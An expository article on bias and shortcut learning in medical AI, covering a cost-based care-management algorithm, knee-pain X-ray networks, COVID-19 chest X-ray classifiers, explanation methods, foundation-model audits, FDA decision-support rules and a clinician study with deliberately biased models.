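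Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same predictors and training process but tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

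### Whether reading the algorithm would have helped

Someone who read the algorithm's formula would probably not have spotted a fault as obvious as the asthma rule. More diagnoses and higher past costs would presumably raise the score, which is correct for predicting future spending. The fault lay in the relationship between spending and illness, which the formula did not contain. A careful reader might have wondered why past bills counted towards a patient's need for care, but could have reached that question much sooner by reading the name of the label.

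Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's output, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that this leaves them to guess why a disparity arises. This audit depended on also knowing the inputs and the label, and on being able to link every score to medical records. A company could disclose all of this while keeping its formula secret.

Knowing that the label was cost was not quite enough to reveal the problem either. The industry had never hidden what it predicted. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs, and universities and government agencies had built similar ones. Sicker people cost more on average, so the choice seemed sensible. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a reliable and well-measured quantity. *A bias evaluation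 checklist for predictive models* now asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, but a reviewer in 2018 could honestly have answered yes. Only a comparison with other measures of health showed that cost was not an appropriate proxy.

That comparison was possible because the missing information existed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe from those that someone could measure but has not, and puts detailed assessments of health needs in the second group. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The programme is meant for the people it would help most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. Changing the label does not test that assumption.

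### Later work on the cost data

The original records are confidential, but Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset with similar statistical patterns, and other researchers have used it to study proxy labels.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse. For example, suppose two patients each cost $5,000 last year, but one lives beside a clinic and the other lives two hours away. The distant patient probably had to be sicker to cost as much. Next year, though, the patient beside the clinic may well cost more, because visits are easy. Adding distance to the model would then improve its predictions of cost but worsen its predictions of illness.

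Their mathematical result makes this precise. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the one that a developer might add. If the prediction of Y′ depends on Z in a straight line, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error on Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

Among patients who are alike on X, a higher Z goes with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers can use their data to calculate how Z relates to the proxy in these patients. They usually don't have the true outcome, Y, so to judge how Z relates to it they must rely on what they know about how the label arose.

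Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea by training two models to predict cost. One had 150 predictors, and the other had 128 because it left out demographics and past spending. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. It also selected more Black patients. This is one way inspecting a model could have helped, since past spending is easy to spot on a list of inputs. But a reader who did not already suspect the label would have had no reason to remove one of its best predictors.

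Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited the synthetic data without using any model's internals. They first converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness. They then sorted patients into "pockets" of people whose features predict illness in similar ways, and calculated two quantities for each pocket c:

μ_c = average of (predicted − observed illness) in the pocket

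δ_c = that average for Black patients − that average for White patients

Modenesi and colleagues detected no overall error across all patients, because the score underestimated illness in the sickest pockets, which held a third of the yearly patient records, and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the pockets where the score was too low for both Black and White patients, and the size of the error also differed by race within pockets. Comparing only the Black and White averages would have combined these two problems, which may need different remedies. The method still needs a measure of illness because, as Modenesi and colleagues note, no audit could have revealed the fault with costs as the only outcome.

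People have to propose the candidate labels, but checking them for bias need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased candidate.

### The standard grade for arthritic knees

For osteoarthritis of the knee, a better label is less obvious. The disease damages the joint and often causes pain. Radiologists usually rate its severity from an X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and reflects visible changes such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint space. Kellgren and Lawrence based the grade on white British populations and published it in 1957.

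The grade predicts knee pain poorly. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reports severe pain in some knees with grade 0 and no pain in some with grade 4. Doctors have tended to attribute these mismatches to causes outside the knee, such as stress or other illnesses.

This reasoning affects Black patients in the United States, who report more pain than other patients with the same grade. If the grade captures everything important in the knee, the extra pain must come from elsewhere, and psychological or social support might be the right response. But if the grade misses something, doctors may be denying these patients physiotherapy or surgery that would help.

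In 2021, Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested these two explanations in a paper in *Nature Medicine*. They trained a neural network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported. If they had trained it to predict the radiologists' grade, it could only have learned to imitate the measure they doubted.

Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. Patients rated their pain during everyday movements on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant no pain. The researchers set aside 1,295 patients for the final test, 16% of whom were Black.

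Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. To see how much of this gap the X-rays could account for, Pierson and colleagues fitted a regression that can be written as:

P = a + b·G + c·S

P is pain, measured here in points below a perfect score. G is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and S is a measure of severity. The number b is the pain gap that remains between Black patients and other patients with the same S. With the radiologists' grade as S, the gap shrank only to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it (95% confidence interval 3–16%). With the network's prediction as S, the gap shrank to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43% (33–56%). The prediction also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%).

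Neither measure predicted an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explained 10%. But a measure can leave most of the variation within each group unexplained and still account for much of the difference in average pain between two groups, which was the researchers' main interest.

### What the network might have detected

Pierson and colleagues wrote that they could not determine which features of the knee the network was using. They made a heat map by covering small parts of an X-ray and measuring how much the prediction changed. In their example, the areas with the most effect were in and around the joint, as one would hope, but the map could not show which features there affected the prediction.

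So Pierson and colleagues tried to rule out explanations one at a time. They checked whether the network was merely combining the features that radiologists already score. Nineteen such features, including the grade, explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, yet adjusting for them left the relationship between the predictions and pain almost unchanged. This suggests that the network detected a signal radiologists don't record. But the study's radiologists had scored most of these features only in patients who developed visible osteoarthritis at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. In the patients given zeros, the network might have picked up faint versions of familiar signs.

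The network might also have recognised race from the image. The total gap equals b plus c times the difference in average severity score between the groups. If the network gave Black patients worse scores merely because it recognised their race, that difference would grow, and the analysis would wrongly attribute part of the gap to the knee. The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and non-Black patients separately, so it was doing more than recognising race, but recognising race could still explain part of the result. A network they trained without any Black patients provides better evidence, because it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times. Pierson and colleagues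 credit the increase to diversity in the training data, though some of the increase could come from recognising race.

Networks can also identify which clinic produced an Osteoarthritis Initiative X-ray more than 95% of the time, and patients differ from clinic to clinic. Pierson and colleagues addressed this by training on four of the five sites and testing on the fifth. On average across the five sites, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap and the grade for 7%. The network's advantage was smaller than before, but it could not have come from recognising the test clinic, because the training data included no X-rays from that clinic.

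The strongest reason for caution came from another group that had used the same X-rays. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health, where Schilling is a surgeon, reports that the predictions were surprisingly accurate, though nothing in a knee could plausibly reveal either habit. The networks must have used patterns that correlate with diet. A similar shortcut would be much harder to recognise in a network trained to predict pain, because pain plausibly does show in a knee. Murphy quotes the team in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* as saying that discovery with an opaque network "demands far greater proof" than finding correlations in an image.

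Two members of this group had earlier worked on another pain network. Hill and colleagues trained it on about 53,000 single-knee images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and it explained 14% of the variation in pain, close to the earlier result. It flagged more than half of 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, but at a similar pain threshold the method also flagged 39% of the knees that hurt less. Hill and colleagues, too, left the question of what the network was detecting to future research. Both groups used the same patients, so their agreement is not external validation.

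### Pain as a label

One objection to Pierson's study is that pain is subjective. Two people with identical knees may answer a pain questionnaire differently, while a grade at least comes from a trained observer. Tradeoffs' *This Algorithm Can Help Docs Better ID Pain in Black Patients* (2021) notes that this subjectivity makes the diagnosis and treatment of pain especially vulnerable to bias.

The objection is weaker here than it seems. The network's only input was X-rays, so it could not learn differences in mood or coping that leave no trace in the image. Such differences add noise and help explain why its individual predictions were poor. Also, among patients with equal pain at the start, those predicted to have worse pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. And pain is much of what patients want treated, so a severity grade that ignores it needs a justification too.

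Hill and colleagues suggest that the amount of pain a network can predict from images is a lower bound on the amount that comes from the structure of the knee. That would be true only if all of the signal came from the knee's structure. Body weight, for instance, affects both pain and how an X-ray looks. Pierson and colleagues found that their network still beat the grade within each weight category, but researchers cannot adjust for factors they haven't thought of. Some or all of the remaining 57% of the racial gap could also come from inside the knee, since an X-ray does not show everything there. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI wrote that the team had set out to settle the question "definitively". Their results make it likely that the standard grade misses something physical, but they don't establish what it is or how much pain it causes.

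### A convenient label and an incomplete one

The hospitals used cost as a label because it was convenient. It was already well known that spending on a patient is an imperfect measure of illness, and the same patients' records contained better ones. The knee grade was meant to measure the disease itself, and it fell short because of what doctors did not know about osteoarthritis. Asking what the grade measures would have produced a correct list of changes visible on an X-ray, without revealing that the list was incomplete.

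As a check on their methods, Pierson and colleagues also trained a network to predict the radiologists' grade. It explained 87% of the variation in grades, while the pain network explained 16% of the variation in pain. A developer choosing between them by score would have picked the wrong model, because the grade network could at best reproduce the radiologists' judgement, including anything they missed.

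Insisting on a readable model might have had a similar effect. A simple formula built from the features that radiologists record would have been easy to inspect, but it could not have included a sign that nobody had recorded. An opaque model was useful here because it was not limited to those features. Its results suggested that the recorded features were incomplete, but researchers still had to find out what was missing.

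That missing explanation matters most for treatment. Under one simulated rule for knee replacement, using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative. An operation helps if it removes the source of the pain, and a surgeon can't judge whether it will from a score that predicts pain for unknown reasons.

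## COVID-19 chest X-rays and models that learn the wrong signs

Nobody could say what the knee-pain networks had detected, or rule out that some of it was a shortcut. The same doubt arose in 2020 about networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The disease was only months old and radiologists were still describing how it looked on X-rays, but many research teams reported high accuracy. A later audit attributed most of that accuracy to features unrelated to the disease.

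There was evidence of this problem before COVID-19. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied pneumonia networks with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI may fall short when analyzing data across multiple health systems* (2018), the networks did significantly worse on data from outside health systems. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes a pneumonia network that relied on which hospital a patient came from. It could infer this from laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that mark the patient's left or right side. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, recognising that hospital's markers improves the network's predictions without using any information from the lungs.

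### Positive and negative images from different places

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee looked at how teams had built the COVID-19 models. Many teams took their positive images from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites. They took their negative images from a much larger collection, typically ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, would therefore separate positive from negative images perfectly.

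The researchers rebuilt this mixed collection and assembled a second one they expected to be safer. All the images in the second collection came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital and the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals at a different time. The researchers trained networks on each collection and tested them on both.

| Training images | AUROC on new images from the same collection | AUROC on the other collection |
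|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and one American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on images from elsewhere, and the Valencia model did no better.

A drop like this can have causes other than a model learning the wrong signs, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks that other teams had designed for COVID-19. X-rays in scientific papers might also show unusually obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and might include patients whose lungs looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional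 Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### How to make a saliency map

The drop in AUROC suggested that the networks used shortcuts, but not which ones. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, the heat maps that highlight the parts of an image with the most influence on a model's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, works like this:

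1. Take the X-ray to be explained, x, and pick a comparison image x′ at random from the COVID-negative training images.
2. Blend the two in a random proportion α, so that each pixel's brightness lies somewhere between its values in x′ and x.
3. Measure how much the model's output f would change if pixel i of the blend became slightly brighter.
4. Multiply that by the difference in the pixel's brightness between x and x′.
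5. Repeat with many comparison images and proportions, and average the results.

As a formula, the importance of pixel i is:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Suppose the model's output rises by 4 for each unit of brightness in some pixel. If the pixel's brightness is 0.9 in this X-ray and averages 0.4 in the comparison images, its importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the comparison images also average 0.9 there, its importance is zero, however sensitive the model is to that pixel.

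The map shows where an image differs from COVID-negative images in ways that affect the model's output. Like the heat map of the knee, it doesn't show which feature in that area matters. Each map also explains only one image, so researchers need many maps to learn how a model usually behaves.

### How to generate a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is a real image altered so that the model makes a different prediction. Comparing it with the original can show what changed as well as where.

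DeGrave and colleagues used a technique called CycleGAN, which trains four networks together. One generator, G, turns COVID-negative X-rays into images that should pass for positive ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell the generated images from real ones, and the generators improve by learning to fool them. A generator could fool its discriminator by producing a convincing X-ray of a completely different patient. To prevent this, the training also penalises any difference between an original and the result of converting it there and back:

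L = E[‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁] + E[‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖₁]

Here X is a negative image, Y is a positive one, and the double bars denote the sum of the differences between pixels. Training therefore discourages the generators from making unnecessary changes.

CycleGAN learns the differences between two sets of images without using the model under investigation, so it may alter features that do not affect the model's predictions. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the altered X-rays through their COVID-19 networks, which reliably put them in the opposite class. The changes must have included most of the features the networks relied on, and perhaps others they did not use. Some other methods avoid this ambiguity by training the generator to change a particular model's predictions.

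### What the COVID-19 networks relied on

Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, and the generators made the lungs more or less opaque in ways that fit what radiologists knew of COVID-19, so the networks had probably learned something about the disease. But the maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers and arrows drawn on figures in scientific papers. Other maps highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The generators often added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the borders.

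The researchers then edited X-rays to test these clues. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on the log-odds scale, which raises the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the output more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, also raised the estimate. Both effects also appeared in a random sample of images. These tests are better evidence than a map because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

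DeGrave reports that cropping each X-ray to its central 75% did not improve results on outside images, even though it cut off many of the markers that networks could use as a shortcut. This is probably because the collections differed in many other ways, so a network could use those differences instead.

These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that it was safe to assume doctors rarely or never used them for patients, because laboratory tests were available. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

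Someone who knows nothing about COVID-19 can still tell that a letter printed on an X-ray is not a sign of the disease. The diaphragm is harder to judge, because a lung disease could possibly affect its position. DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious of it because radiologists did not routinely use it to assess COVID-19, and because patients' positions differed between the collections. The second reason is stronger, because the list of signs that radiologists used was new in 2020, and a real sign missing from that list would have looked the same as a shortcut on a saliency map.

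### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

After the pneumonia study, anyone auditing a chest X-ray model had reason to check the markers. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts to test whether explanations would reveal them to investigators who had no such hint.

The researchers first checked that their models depended on the planted signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They took signal-free images that a model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to the class the signal had accompanied in training. They treated the model as dependent if it switched more than 85% of the time. A "normal" model switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

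They tested saliency maps and two other types of explanation. Concept activation requires the user to supply examples of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and measures how much the model's output depends on that concept. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

To score the saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used an index of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. For the bone-age models and the hospital tag, the four mapping methods gave these results:

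| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Dependent model, image with tag, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Normal model, image with tag, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 |
| Dependent model against normal model, image without tag | 0.35–0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth |

The first row is encouraging, but the second means that the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. The last row covers the case where an investigator doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. For three of the methods, the two models' maps looked different. But an investigator usually has no normal version of the model to compare against, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

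Concept activation gave fewer false alarms, but it could only test concepts that someone had thought of. When the researchers left out the planted signal and compared only ordinary medical concepts, they could not distinguish the dependent model from the normal one. Saliency maps and concept activation both performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the investigator knew about it. Training point ranking responded to all three signals. For each, the training images that most influenced a dependent model more often contained the planted signal. But the investigator had to know the signal in advance and choose a test image that contained it.

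In the study with 200 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. Without a warning, participants gave a dependent model a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanation and 3 if they saw any of the three types. The explanations seem to have made people a little more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and people who saw the training point ranking also gave the normal model a 3. The median fell to 2 only for participants who had both a warning and concept activation. Other experiments have tested clinicians, who may respond differently.

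*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Both studies depend on planted signals, because researchers need to know the right answer to score an explanation. It is therefore hard to say how well either result carries over to shortcuts that arise by accident. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can exploit subtle cues in medical images that people cannot see, so even a warned investigator might look at one and miss it.

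These results matter most for poorly understood diseases because recognizing that a model has learned the wrong signs can require knowledge of the disease. Hospitals add tags and markers to images, so people can identify these as possible wrong signs without studying the disease. But to identify a feature inside the body as a possible wrong sign, they need to know which features the disease should and should not affect.

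### Skin-lesion classifiers and the dermatologists' judgement

Doctors know much more about the appearance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, than about how COVID-19 looks on chest X-rays. They have checklists for melanoma, which developers programmed directly into early software. Newer classifiers learn features from images, so their developers don't choose them.

A saliency map that highlighted a mole would not show whether its colour, border or pattern had affected the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford therefore generated counterfactual images and asked dermatologists to identify what had changed. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, according to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024).

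DeGrave reports that a range of skin classifiers relied partly on detailed medical features that dermatologists also use, some of them highly specific. The classifiers also frequently relied on features that were probably undesirable and medically irrelevant, including artefacts of how the picture was taken. Features thus counted as sensible if dermatologists used them in their own practice. This is a reasonable test for melanoma, though DeGrave acknowledges that a model's unexpected behaviour could in principle reveal a new way to detect a disease.

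Sometimes an experiment can show whether a model relies on the wrong signs without using generated images. DeGrave describes a study of a skin-cancer classifier with European approval. Investigators compared its output before and after applying gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, to patients' skin. The ink changed the output even though it did not change the lesion.

### Explanations compared with external validation

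External validation has a big advantage over explanations: it can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess what the shortcut is. If the AUROC falls at another hospital, something is wrong. The COVID-19 audit began this way, and the maps and generated images then helped identify the cause.

But external validation misses shortcuts that work in both the training data and the outside data. In both COVID-19 collections, the disease was more common in men than in women, and patients' positions differed in similar ways between positive and negative images. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained their networks to predict a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, the AUROC was at least 0.94 even on outside images. They concluded that shortcuts probably also contributed to the remaining AUROC of 0.76. This is plausible, but less certain than the result with the markers. As *Adaptation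 of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, a model may contain information about a patient or hospital without using it for its prediction. Stronger evidence comes from altering the cue, breaking its link with the label, or imaging the same tissue under different conditions.

Explanations can also give false reassurance. Several teams that built COVID-19 models had published saliency maps for one to three X-rays and noticed no shortcuts. The COVID-Net team was one of them, and its design lost much of its accuracy on outside images in the later audit. DeGrave recommends examining a large sample instead, but concedes that this takes a lot of work and may require medical knowledge.

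Researchers can also test the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one type of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut is available to any other model trained on them. The test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Someone must still propose each type of shortcut to test.

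Better data can help even when nobody has identified the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although this dataset had only about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Valencia collection, the AUROC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80. Janizek told Physics World that collecting better data had a much larger effect than changing the network's design. The paper's abstract calls explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use, but its results support careful data collection at least as strongly. The two approaches are compatible, and saliency maps for the improved network still showed some attention to shortcuts.

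### Audits of foundation models

Developers build many newer systems by adapting a foundation model to particular tasks. A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images, often with their written reports. Training on more data does not necessarily remove shortcuts.

A well-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain that is visible on X-rays. A model that relies on drains will do well on patients who have already been treated, but untreated patients are the ones who need the diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. They tested MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest X-rays, by training simple classifiers on its internal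 layers. The final classifier scored 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without.

This gap is much smaller, but the labels make it hard to interpret. Another model had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of the images and found drains in three labelled "no drain". The classifier was also overconfident, which the AUROC did not show.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, looked for a less obvious kind of shortcut, in which a model uses signs of one disease to predict another. Their program edits a real X-ray to add a finding that the user describes in words. They took X-rays with no reported findings, added one, and checked what four existing models predicted for the others. Adding a lung mass raised the predictions of Ark+, a foundation model, for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Ark+ seems to have treated signs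 of one illness as signs of illness in general.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the edits sometimes changed more than intended. Radiologists judged 93% of the images realistic, but an unrequested enlarged heart often appeared, including in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was correct. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the program may make changes too subtle for people to see. Adding edited images to their own model's training data still improved its AUROC for five of six findings in external tests. The model then tended to make the opposite mistake, underestimating one finding when another was present, because each edited image had only one added finding.

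Another approach is to remove unwanted information from a foundation model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment with UNI, a pathology image model whose internal features predicted the source hospital with an AUROC of 0.948. After researchers suppressed that information, the AUROC for hospital fell to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The small drop for disease might reflect the loss of a shortcut, or the loss of information about real differences between the hospitals' patients that was valid evidence for diagnosis.

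*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents for part of the auditing. An agent receives the five chest X-rays that most activate one of a model's internal features, and scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly spurious). Agents could check many more features than radiologists have time for. But the agents are told in advance that every patient with pneumothorax in the training data has a chest drain, so they have been given the sign to look for, like the warned participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

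<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: source S12 (the preprint of the skin-lesion audit) is not used here, because it is still undecided whether the bar on the journal's page covers it. The skin-lesion passage rests on S7, S10 and the section brief, so it lacks the individual features and the details of how the dermatologists worked. -->

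## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

The researchers who audited the COVID-19 and skin-lesion models could study them at length and test their suspicions by experiment. Doctors using a model at work usually can't do either. Even so, American law gives special treatment to software whose recommendations a doctor can review, on the reasoning that the doctor will then rely mainly on their own judgement.

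### The American rule on decision support

Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device in the United States. Its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

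1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

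The FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets these criteria, which is not legally binding but shows developers what to expect. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced guidance from 2022. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

The first criterion excludes any model that reads X-rays, skin photographs or heart tracings, so such models remain devices however well their developers explain them. The pneumonia model made of curves could meet it, because it used single measurements, such as blood test results, and X-ray findings already reported by someone.

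For the second criterion, the FDA wants "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the relevance of the information. In one example from the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would enforce them if the program also used genetic variants with no established relevance. A model that picked up an unknown sign of disease would therefore stay under FDA oversight. This fits the fourth criterion, since a doctor can hardly review a reason that medicine does not yet understand.

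*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes two important changes from the FDA's 2022 guidance. The older guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also accepts some risk scores, although software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours is still a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

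### What a doctor should be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including whose data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should give the relevant details and flag anything missing or unexpected, such as a blank test result.

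A developer can satisfy the FDA without an inherently interpretable model, because the FDA accepts a summary of the general approach and lists machine learning among the approaches a developer might name. But a recommendation alone is not enough. In one example that passes, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines. Another program, which suggests what to do after a mammogram based on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, fails because the doctor can't tell which facts it took from the patient's record, whether its training cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

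The FDA also excludes urgent decisions, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no prompt came. The FDA expects this bias to get worse when a doctor has no time to consider other information. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device. The developers of one such system, Sepsis Watch, chose not to show doctors any reasons. Cooley objects that the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That objection is fair, but newer experiments with clinicians support the FDA's concern.

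The European Union's AI Act does not offer this kind of exemption. It treats most medical devices that use AI as high-risk, and requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. That duty does not apply yet, because an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation when an AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, much as American credit law entitles rejected applicants to reasons. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it does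 not cover devices that are high-risk solely because they are medical products.

The American exemption relies more on the individual doctor, because software can be exempt from FDA oversight if doctors can review its recommendations. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it does not ask in its guidance for evidence that doctors reject bad recommendations after reviewing them.

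### An experiment with deliberately biased models

In a 2023 *JAMA* paper, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states.

According to The Hospitalist, participants in the study viewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They had no help with the first two cases, and 73%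 of those judgements were correct. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see each prediction with a heat map of the X-ray as an explanation. The other 231 saw only the prediction.

Some predictions came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The heat map could highlight low bone density, which is common in old age but not a sign of pneumonia. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

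| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered 2.2 of those points, an improvement that was not statistically significant. If the heat maps had enabled participants to recognise and ignore the biased models, their accuracy should have returned to about 73%.

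The biased models mainly led participants to diagnose illnesses that the patients didn't have. This lowered specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom participants correctly judged not to have it. A clinician who made this kind of error could give antibiotics to someone who actually has heart failure.

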